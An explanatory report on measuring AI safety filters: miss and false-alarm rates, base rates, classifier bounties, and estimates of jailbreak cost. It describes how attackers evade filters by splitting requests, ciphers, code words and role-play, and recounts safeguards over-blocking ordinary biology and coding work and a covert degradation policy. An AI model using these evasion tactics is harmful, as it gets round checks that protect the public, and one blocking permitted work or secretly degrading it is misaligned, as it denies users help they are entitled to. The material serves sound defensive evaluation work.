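A test with no failures can still provide information about rare ones. A prompt that gets a harmless reply in the test might get a harmful one once in 10,000 tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words, or by sampling many replies to the same prompt. These measurements show which prompts came closest to causing a failure.

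They then estimate how much higher the worst probabilities would be with more prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large n, −ln Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. They fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in their test and extrapolate to larger n.

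For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Then −ln Q falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor twice more predicts that one prompt in 10,000 exceeds 0.56% and one in 100,000 exceeds 2.1%. A test of 1,000 prompts could thus provide evidence of a prompt that fails once in 50 tries, even if every reply in the test was harmless.

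Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence.

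They also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all n prompts, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability of failure on prompt i. This chance could be high even when no single prompt was likely to fail. Forecasts made from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. That is too rough to certify a filter, but it may be enough for a developer to judge whether to expect a failure in the first month or almost never.

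The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt, though the researchers acknowledge that real attackers may. The forecast rests on only ten values, so it can change considerably from one test set to another, and a small set may contain no prompts of the most dangerous kind. The researchers simulated deployments at most a thousand times the size of the test, while popular services handle billions of prompts.

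To apply the method to a filter, the developer would also have to count only the harmful replies that the filter let through, which again takes a separate judge. The experiments measured the models' replies, mostly by calculating the probability of one specific harmful sentence, so they do not show how well the method would forecast a filter's misses.

Forecasts can also help decide where to search. In one experiment, a red team could generate prompts with a cheap model or with one that cost 10 to 100 times as much. Choosing by forecast gave the better use of a fixed budget 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

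### New topics, languages and styles

A filter can receive unfamiliar inputs even when no one is attacking it, and its miss rate may then be higher than it was in testing. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) reports on a contest to classify transcripts of AI models as safe or unsafe. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a multilingual classifier scored 0.834 on validation data that resembled its training data, but only 0.448 on the contest's test data. All the other trained classifiers that the team tried also scored far lower on the test data.

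The team did better with a simple rule. The rule labelled a transcript unsafe if Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the user's request harmful and a set of more than 100 text patterns, covering 22 languages, found no refusal. It scored 0.66 and took third place. The scores combine misses with false alarms, so they can't be converted into a miss rate, but they show that a good result on familiar data can mean little.

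Unfamiliar topics do not always cause such a collapse. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested a classifier that checks users' prompts. The researchers randomly chose four of the 16 risk topics in a public dataset and removed them from the training data. The classifier still recognised most unsafe prompts on those topics, with a notable drop only for copyright violations, where it caught 62.2%. The unfamiliar topics came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so the writing style was probably familiar. That may explain why this classifier's performance fell less than that of the classifiers in the contest.

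The paper calls a detection rate of 62.2% reasonable for a topic the classifier was not trained on, but a filter with that rate would miss 38% of harmful requests on the topic. If 5% of all harmful requests concerned that topic, the overall miss rate would be about 1.9% even if the filter caught everything else.

A low average miss rate can hide a high miss rate in one language. To show a miss rate below 0.1% in each of 20 languages, a developer needs to test about 3,000 harmful examples per language, or 60,000 in all, with no misses. A test of 3,000 examples, nearly all in English, could support the same figure for the average but would show almost nothing about the other 19 languages.

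### The detection rates that OpenAI publishes

Developers publish some results for their own filters in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. They usually report recall, the share of harmful examples that the filter catches (100% minus the miss rate). OpenAI reported 84% recall for the monitor on ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025 (*chatgpt agent evals and safeguards*).

For the GPT-5.6 preview in June 2026, OpenAI reported catch rates of 94.8% for biology and 81.6% for cybersecurity, so the miss rates were 5.2% and 18.4%. For biology, the monitor caught 87.7% when it checked prompts and 89.7% when it checked the model's output. For cybersecurity, the figures were 71.6% and 81.0%.

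These rates are far above one in 100,000, but they do not describe ordinary traffic. OpenAI deliberately made the test difficult, using borderline cases from real use, conversations that its investigators wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not seen in practice. Experts checked the examples. The miss rate would be lower on an easier test and higher on one made up of successful attacks. The published table omits the number of examples and the false alarm rate, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval or tell how much harmless work the monitor would block.

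Sample size is a smaller problem at a miss rate near 5% than it was for Redwood. If the biology test had 500 examples, a miss rate of 5.2% would have a confidence interval of about 3.5% to 7.5%, which is precise enough for most decisions. The test would still not measure the miss rate for kinds of misuse that OpenAI left out.

OpenAI does not claim that its monitor catches everything. For biology, it is less concerned about a single reply getting through, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. That reasoning makes a 5% miss rate easier to accept, but it depends on no single miss being catastrophic.

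An outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave lower figures. SecureBio gave OpenAI's models, with their safeguards, requests that it thought they should refuse. According to OpenAI's later card, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of them, while OpenAI's own biology test had found 94.8% for the monitor. The two results measure different things, because SecureBio used its own requests and counted refusals by the model as well as blocks by the filters. SecureBio also noted that the replies it did not count as refusals varied substantially in risk. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the same category of requests, but it answered only 95.3% of harmless ones, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

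## What does an alarm mean when harm is rare?

In SecureBio's test, GPT-6 Astra refused a few percent of harmless requests. The same rate causes far more trouble on a live service, because almost everything users send there is harmless. Even a filter that rarely makes a mistake can then raise many more false alarms than true ones.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an exchange is harmful once the filter has flagged it, which is the filter's precision. Let b be the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. The filter correctly flags a share b(1 − m) of all traffic and wrongly flags a share (1 − b)f, so:

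precision = b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, one in 100,000 is harmful, and the filter catches 95% of the harmful ones. The filter then flags 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges each day. If its false alarm rate is 0.05%, it also flags about 5,000 harmless exchanges, so only 1.9% of its alarms are correct. At a false alarm rate of 0.38%, it flags about 38,000 harmless exchanges, and the share of correct alarms drops to 0.25%.

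Catching more of the harmful exchanges hardly improves precision. At the lower false alarm rate, a filter that caught all 100 would still have a precision of only 2.0%. Halving the false alarms would raise precision to 3.7%.

The base rate in this example is invented, and a developer can't easily measure the real one, because that would mean finding the harmful exchanges that the filter missed. The result depends heavily on it. For a filter that catches 95% of harmful exchanges, the precision is:

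| Harmful share of traffic | 0.05% false alarm rate | 0.38% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 66% | 20% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.9% | 0.25% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.19% | 0.025% |

The top row is typical of a benchmark. LlamaGuard's 94% precision came from a test in which half the requests were harmful. With the same miss and false alarm rates on the traffic in the example, LlamaGuard would flag about 600,000 harmless exchanges a day along with 96 harmful ones, a precision of 0.016%. This probably overstates the false alarms, since Xin and colleagues chose harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, and most real requests are on unrelated topics. Miss and false alarm rates can carry over from a benchmark to live traffic if the examples resemble what users send, but for precision to carry over, the share of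 harmful examples must also be the same.

### Flag rates and false alarm rates

The two false alarm rates in the example resemble figures for Anthropic's classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues ran their newest system for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. The figure for Anthropic's first such system was 0.38%.

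The 0.05% is a flag rate, the share of all queries that the filter flags, rightly or wrongly. In its summary of the work, Anthropic describes the same number as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false alarm rate. The two rates are nearly equal when harm is rare, because the flag rate is f + b(1 − m − f) and so can exceed the false alarm rate, f, by at most b. In the example, the flag rate is 0.051% and the false alarm rate is 0.050%.

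Developers can therefore estimate the false alarm rate by counting alarms, without reading any of them. This estimate fails if harm is more common than they think. If one query in 2,000 were harmful, a filter that flagged 0.05% of queries could be correct every time.

The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates how much the new design reduced false alarms. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. They had set its threshold for a rate of 0.1%, so even the flag rate changed somewhat between the test data and live use.

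### Axelsson and the intrusion alarms

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms are the limiting factor for software that watches computers for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. For example, if a medical test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

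The journal version a year later, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applies this to a small site with a few dozen computers. The site produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is two in 100,000 records. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false alarm rate must be as low as 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 0.1%, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real. The catch rate matters much less, since a detector that catches only 70% of intrusions at the 0.001% false alarm rate still has 58% of its alarms real.

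Axelsson assumed these figures instead of measuring them, but moderate changes to them would not alter the conclusion. The evidence on how people respond to false alarms was thinner. No one had run experiments with security staff, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most operators lose faith completely in a device whose alarms are wrong half the time. Axelsson also cited a 1948 source for the advice that burglars should tackle an alarm system while the building is in normal use, when guards who are used to false alarms are more likely to be lax.

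We also learn little from the absence of an alarm. In the chatbot example, 99.99995% of the exchanges that pass the filter are harmless, but so are 99.999% of all exchanges.

### Choosing a response

Whether low precision matters depends on how the developer responds to an alarm. Suppose the response prevents harm worth L when the alarm is true and causes a loss of C when it is false. At precision p, the response is worthwhile if pL > (1 − p)C. In the example with 95 true alarms and 5,000 false ones, L must be more than about 53 times C.

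Automatic blocking can meet this condition. If a wrongly blocked user loses 50 cents' worth of help, blocking is worthwhile when each harmful exchange it stops would have done more than about $26 of damage. Help with a weapon or a serious cyberattack can easily do more damage than that.

A false alarm does even less harm if the flagged request is rerouted to a less capable model, because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other areas. At launch, when a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user got a notice. Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal". Rerouting also makes a cautious filter easier to defend, since with each false alarm the user loses only the difference between the two models.

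Hiding a filter's response from users is also a poor choice when precision is low, because people who don't know about a false alarm can't report it or take the task elsewhere. Anthropic's original policy for requests about developing frontier language models was to make Fable less effective without telling the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes a "huge outcry", after which Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible.

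Human review costs much more per alarm. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing the example's 5,095 daily alarms would take about 425 hours, or 53 full-time reviewers. Each reviewer would read 96 flagged exchanges in a shift and find about two that were harmful. At the 0.38% false alarm rate, the service would need about 400 reviewers. If reviewers respond to these alarms as the plant operators Axelsson describes did, they would also start dismissing the real ones.

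If one in 100 replies in a red team's results is harmful, a filter with the same error rates has a precision of 95%. The real precision would probably be lower, because harmless replies to hostile prompts are more likely to look suspicious, but the same reviewers would still spend much less of their time on false alarms.

At this precision, banning accounts over a single alarm would be indefensible. If each alarm came from a different account, the service would ban 5,000 innocent people a day to remove 95 who had misused it. Having someone check each alarm first would help, but many bans would still be wrong. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the harmful exchanges and cleared 99% of the harmless ones, they would ban about 86 people rightly and 50 wrongly, so more than a third of the bans would be mistakes.

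Reporting users to the police requires even higher precision, because a wrongly reported user may face a search or an arrest, while a wrongly blocked user can just rephrase the question. The police would also have to investigate every report, and if too many were false, they would have good reason to stop reading them.

A developer can use one classifier for several of these responses by setting a separate threshold for each. For example, the developer might reroute any output that scores above 0.5 and send only those above 0.99 to a reviewer. This works if precision rises with the score, which the developer can check by having people label a sample of alarms from each score range.

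Anthropic already varies one penalty, charging for blocked requests, by category. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that users pay for requests blocked before any output by the classifiers for biology, frontier model development and distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival). Other requests blocked at that stage are free. Anthropic charges in these three categories to disrupt coordinated attacks, and notes that they had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Low false positive rates limit how many people are charged wrongly, but whether most of those charged are attackers also depends on how common attacks are.

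### Raising the base rate

A first check that uses little compute can remove most harmless traffic before a more accurate classifier checks the rest. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a probe that reads the model's internal activations passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. In the example, that would be 550,000 exchanges a day. If those included all 100 harmful ones, the base rate for the larger classifier would be one in 5,500 instead of one in 100,000.

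The larger classifier could then wrongly flag a much larger share of the harmless exchanges it receives, 0.9%, and there would still be only 5,000 false alarms. That rate is harder to achieve on these exchanges than on all traffic, because the probe has already removed the ones that are easiest to recognise as harmless. The probe can raise many false alarms, since its alarms only trigger another check. Anthropic compares this to passing a request to a manager instead of declining it. But if the probe misses a harmful exchange, the larger classifier never checks it.

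Combining alarms across a user's history can raise precision much further. Suppose the 10 million daily exchanges come from a million accounts that each send 300 a month, and ten of those accounts send all the harmful exchanges and nothing else. With a 0.05% false alarm rate, about 14% of innocent users get at least one false alarm in a month. But if false alarms occur at random, an innocent user's chance of getting five or more is only about one in 1.8 million. Banning accounts after five alarms in a month would catch all ten attackers and, on average, less than one innocent user.

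In practice, false alarms fall mainly on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. If a tenth of the false alarms went to 1,000 biologists, each would average 15 a month, and the rule would ban nearly all of the biologists along with the ten attackers. Its precision would be about 1%, lower than that of a single alarm. An attacker could also stay below the limit by using several accounts.

Knowing who the users are helps a developer interpret alarms triggered by biologists. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified professionals access to models with more permissive biology safeguards. A virology question from someone with a confirmed research job is less likely to be part of an attack than the same question from an unverified user, so the developer can reasonably require stronger evidence before blocking it.

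*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) also considers when to act on repeated signals. Acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring all signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise.

A developer needs records to do any of this. For Fable 5 and models of similar or greater capability, Anthropic requires all traffic to be retained for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false alarms. Customers, including businesses with confidential material, lose some privacy as a result.

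### How false alarms determine the miss rate

Users complain about false alarms, but misses mostly go unnoticed, and the people who benefit from them have no reason to report them. This puts steady pressure on developers to raise the threshold, and every increase lets more harmful exchanges through. Cunningham and colleagues write that the first system's refusal rate and computing requirements limited how far Anthropic could deploy it.

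Suppose the classifier's scores for harmless and harmful exchanges follow two bell curves of equal width. At one threshold, the filter flags 0.38% of harmless exchanges and misses 5% of harmful ones. If the developer raises the threshold to cut the false alarm rate to 0.05%, the miss rate rises to about 15%. With the example's traffic, the filter then flags 33,000 fewer innocent users and misses about ten more harmful exchanges each day.

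Ordinary users would probably welcome that trade. But an attacker who needed 20 independent tries on average to get a harmful reply past the filter would now need fewer than seven. The developer chose the threshold to suit millions of harmless users, but its higher miss rate also helps the attacker.

A better classifier can reduce both false alarms and misses. Cunningham and colleagues' final system resisted their red team better than the older design while flagging less production traffic. With any given classifier, though, the developer still has to choose between fewer false alarms and fewer misses. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin than in any earlier launch, knowingly blocking more harmless requests to miss fewer harmful ones.

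### What over-blocking cost in 2026

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries for the weapons classifiers, partly because the Fable classifiers cover far more topics. A session can also contain many requests, any of which can raise an alarm. If alarms were independent, a rate of 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.5% of requests if each session had ten requests, and about 0.05% if each had 100.

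An average over all sessions is a poor measure of how the classifiers affect the people they affect most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because finishing a narrower classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Many of the blocks on harmless questions were therefore not classifier errors, since Anthropic had trained the classifier to block those questions.

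In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in its tests. If the mix of requests stayed the same, at least that share of the earlier rerouting had affected requests that Anthropic was now willing to let Fable answer. The update mainly helped with everyday topics such as interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and studying biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic had checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no miss rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the reduction in false alarms came with more misses.

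Some of the affected work was only loosely connected with biology. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes an attempt to use Fable to rewrite salmon, a widely used program for analysing RNA data, in the programming language Rust. Patro had already converted several other programs, mostly with the help of Opus models, and wrote a detailed plan for this one. Fable's safeguards immediately flagged the request and gave the option of sending it to Opus 4.8. Patro eventually finished the rewrite, but the false alarm contributed to Patro's verdict that Fable was not useful for research-level computer science.

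Security workers had similar complaints. A day after the launch, Franceschi-Bicchierai, in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, quoted one researcher who said that "even asking for a code review" triggered the guardrails. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for fewer restrictions, and OpenAI runs a similar program.

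In late June, Anthropic added a classifier to stop a newly reported way around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In a later post on the cyber safeguards, Anthropic said that it does not intend to block debugging or secure coding, but that it still blocks "a large fraction" of low-risk requests that could serve either attack or defence, such as scanning publicly accessible systems.

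Anthropic has acknowledged that many users find the safeguards too broad. Individual complaints are evidence of which kinds of work suffer, but not of how often requests are blocked, because people whose requests go through have little reason to write about it. A measured false alarm rate for biologists, or for programmers working on security, would be more useful than either the complaints or the 5% average.

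Over-blocking also interfered with outside testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the safeguards refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators also withheld their private prompts because of the 30-day retention rule.

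## What does it cost an attacker to get past a filter?

A filter's average miss rate is a poor predictor of how often an adaptive attacker will succeed, because the attacker can reuse any prompt that gets through. Their success rate is close to zero for most of the search but can be very high once they find such a prompt.

Anthropic's tests of its weapons classifiers show how much the rate of finding a jailbreak can differ from the rate at which it works once found. In one test, people competing for a bounty sent 695,000 queries and found 13 serious jailbreaks, or about one for every 53,000 queries. But anyone who had one of those 13 could use it to get detailed answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions.

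The time an attacker spends searching is therefore more informative than either percentage. If it takes 30 hours to find a jailbreak that works for 300 questions, the attacker spends six minutes per question, but that rises to three hours if the developer notices and fixes the weakness after ten questions.

### How attackers evade filters

An attacker can split a harmful request into pieces that look harmless separately, either within one long prompt or over many turns of a conversation. They can get the model to disguise its answer, for example with a cipher or agreed code words, so that an output filter receives innocent-looking text. They can also invent a professional reason for the request or present it as role-play. Attackers often combine splitting and disguise because splitting mainly defeats checks on the prompt, while disguise mainly defeats checks on the reply.

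Attackers can automate the search too. A primer from the US Government Accountability Office describes attacks in which two or more AI systems reword a harmful request and judge the results until a version gets through. Perez and colleagues' automated red teaming works in much the same way.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described Anthropic's first system of this kind. The "constitution" is a list of rules, in ordinary language, about which content to allow and which to block. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model wrote prompts and replies for each category of content. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples, recast some in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model generate new attacks, so adversarial search helped to build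 the filter.

One classifier checks prompts and another checks replies. At every token, the output classifier estimates again whether the complete reply will be harmful, so it can stop a reply partway through.

To test a prototype filter, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it over two months, with rewards of up to $15,000. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it by a cautious estimate, and 4,720 by the central one. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To succeed, a single jailbreak had to get all ten answered with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nobody managed this. Under a stricter standard, which required a level of detail similar to that model's, nobody got more than six answers.

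Sharma and colleagues chose this standard because they expect an unskilled attacker to need reliable, detailed help with nearly every step of making a weapon. Harm is still possible under this standard, because the participants did extract some dangerous information, and an attacker with scientific training might need help with only three or four of the ten questions.

One participant seemed to have succeeded, but the cause was a bug in the surrounding software, which could release up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. The classifier had worked correctly, so testing it alone would not have revealed the bug. Cunningham and colleagues later reported that other infrastructure bugs had also created effective jailbreaks.

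The prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing for normal service, so the researchers trained lighter classifiers. These raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by 23.7%. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks, they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. This left a gap in the evidence, because the thousands of hours of human attacks had targeted the prototype, and the automated attacks on the lighter classifiers could not adapt in response.

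For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons with the classifiers running. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000. The 339 participants who got past at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

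Nothing in the 4.4% figure could have told Anthropic whether the filter would last five hours, five days or five months.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the filter and retrain the classifiers once it found a weakness. Both points are fair, but the second makes a real attack harder only if the developer notices it.

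### Judging the prompt and reply together

Ciphers and substituted words were among the most successful tactics in the public challenge. Further testing by Cunningham and colleagues confirmed the weakness. Attackers hid a request in scattered pieces to get past the input classifier, then had the model disguise its answer to get past the output classifier.

However good a classifier is, it can't distinguish a coded answer from an ordinary reply that reads the same way if it receives only the reply. Suppose a reply reads like a recipe, and one in 1,000 such replies is really a coded answer to a dangerous question. The most accurate score the classifier can give each of them is 0.001, so it must either let the coded answer through or block 999 real recipes along with it. If the classifier also receives the prompt in which the user set up the code, it can give that exchange a high score and the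 real recipes low ones.

Such exchange classifiers also help against split requests. The model usually has to put the pieces together before it can answer, and the text in which it does this often resembles the ciphers the classifier has learned to block. An attacker facing two separate filters needs a prompt and a reply that each look harmless, but an exchange classifier also checks whether they look harmless together.

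Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, again by offering bounties for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about weapons. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of the eight answered with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards:

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Jailbreaks that answered all eight | Relative computing cost |
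|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 100% |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 | 150% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 28% |
| Final system, with a probe as the first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 3.5% |

The final system needs little extra computation because its first stage, a probe, reuses calculations the model already made to write the reply. The second stage combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's score, which helps because a probe and a classifier share fewer errors than two such classifiers would. The system flagged only 0.05% of live traffic, so its better result did not come from blocking far more of ordinary users' requests.

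The evidence that it is the hardest of the four to break is weaker than it looks in the table. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is stronger. The three systems that use them had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest system's rate. But some of that improvement may be due to model size, because the oldest system checked replies with a smaller model than the single exchange classifier did.

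The test conditions also changed. For the last two systems, the researchers replaced four of the questions, gave participants sample questions with scoring guides, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Those changes probably helped the attackers. But the researchers also cut the rewards for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged participants from reporting them.

Counting vulnerabilities per query can also mislead, because the rate can fall without the filter getting any stronger. Participants sent the final system about 114 queries an hour, far more than anyone could compose with much care. An attacker who automates minor variations can double the number of queries with little extra thought, which lowers the rate.

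Time is a more natural measure of cost, but it can be counted in two ways. The person who found the final system's one vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it, while all the participants together spent about 1,736 hours. At $100 an hour, those come to $3,000 and about $174,000. A skilled attacker's cost may be close to the first figure, but someone who had to hire a similar crowd and wait for one of them to succeed would pay closer to the second.

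The reported times for the other systems do not show a steady improvement. The four jailbreaks that answered every question against the oldest system took 27 hours on average, and the only one against the single exchange classifier took 100 hours. The five high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took 33 hours on average. With so few successes, one unusually quick or persistent person can change these averages greatly.

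### When a search finds nothing

In the table, no jailbreak got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions, despite 569,000 queries and a large bounty. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

This is probably the most important result in the paper for anyone deciding when to stop searching. The rule of three applies to people as well as to test examples. If 100 people each make a similar effort and none succeeds, a developer can be 95% confident that another person from the same group would have less than about a 3% chance of succeeding. But the calculation doesn't apply to people outside that group. The experts differed from most bounty hunters in skill and tools, so the bounty's failure did not indicate whether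 the experts would fail too.

A much larger bounty might not have helped. Another half-million queries from the same participants would have narrowed the estimate of how often those participants succeed, but the developer needed to know how often more skilled attackers would. When a search finds nothing, changing the searchers or their tools can be more useful than continuing it. A bounty also misses jailbreaks found by people who would rather keep them than report them for $35,000.

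The final system's clean record has the same limitation, since it comes from 1,736 hours of the same kind of bounty. Cunningham and colleagues call regular human red teaming essential and warn that developers who rely on synthetic tests can end up with a filter that does well on a limited set of cases and poorly elsewhere. They also tested individual classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers, and about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against their best probe. That test is useful for comparing designs, but recorded attacks can't adapt to a new filter.

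In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's red team poses as attackers and tries to get answers that violate a company's policies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that the team had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, though the time needed varied widely. For one leading system, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that worked across requests about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, a similar jailbreak took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique.

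That is real progress. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts, and a novice can't copy an unpublished technique from a forum. But seven hours is only one working day for one expert, and two systems are too few to establish a trend. AISI measured whether the models complied with requests, and it cautions that compliance does not show whether the information was accurate or a novice could use it.

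Biological misuse is also among the most heavily defended areas. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI researcher described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. A developer that reports results only for its best-defended subject can therefore give a very misleading picture of its defenses in other subjects.

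AISI found that the strength of a system's safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the company had put into them. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Greater capability can even help an attacker, because the attacker and the model may be able to communicate in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model does not understand. Developers may therefore need to retest a filter that worked well for one model when they put a more capable one behind it.

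*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) estimates, for four leading models, how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in a domain. The estimates assume the attacker has a toolkit that breaks known jailbreaks into components and recombines them automatically. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts to make the estimates.

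Finding a universal jailbreak, one that worked in every domain tested, cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok 4.5, finding a jailbreak for cyberattacks alone cost $24. No universal jailbreak was found for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and finding one this way was estimated to cost more than $14,000.

The $14,000 figure is a lower limit for one method of attack, and other methods might be cheaper. FAR.AI assumed an attacker who makes little effort and withheld some attacks from the test. Expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. Fable 5's safeguards had also needed a repair only a month earlier.

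Even if the $14,000 were exact, it might not be what an attacker has to pay. If several models can help with the same task, the attacker's cost is the lowest of their prices:

C = min(C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ)

Doubling the cost of breaking Fable 5 won't stop an attacker who can do the same damage with Grok 4.5 for $58. It does make it more expensive to get help that only Fable 5 can give, which may be the most dangerous help available. AISI also argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving others more time to prepare.

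### What evasion does to the answer

A jailbreak that gets past the filter may still produce a poor answer, because the model has to decode a disguised request, solve the problem and disguise the result. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using two attacks that split the request and obscured the reply. Claude Opus 4's score fell from its normal 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

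Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

Losses like these could matter more in a long task than in a test. If a task needs ten correct answers in a row and the model gets each one right 74.2% of the time, it has about a 5% chance of getting them all right. At 49%, the chance is below 0.1%. In real tasks, people can check and correct their work, but an unskilled attacker will have trouble telling which answers are wrong. If the answers are bad enough, a filter can protect people even when an attacker gets past it.

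A developer can't count on this, though. The two attacks reduced the model's ability by very different amounts, and Cunningham and colleagues think attackers can probably develop others that reduce it less. AISI's results suggest that some already have. It reports that the answers its universal jailbreaks extract are almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

A better model can also lose more accuracy to an attack and still score well. A model that scored 95% could lose a quarter of its advantage over guessing and still score 77.5%, which is more than Opus 4 scored without any attack.

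### The GAO's covert tests

Most of these measurements come from specialists or from people competing for prizes. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, describes covert tests closer to what an ordinary user might do. In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They asked two of the chatbots for help planning a bombing and the other two for help planning an attack on the electrical grid.

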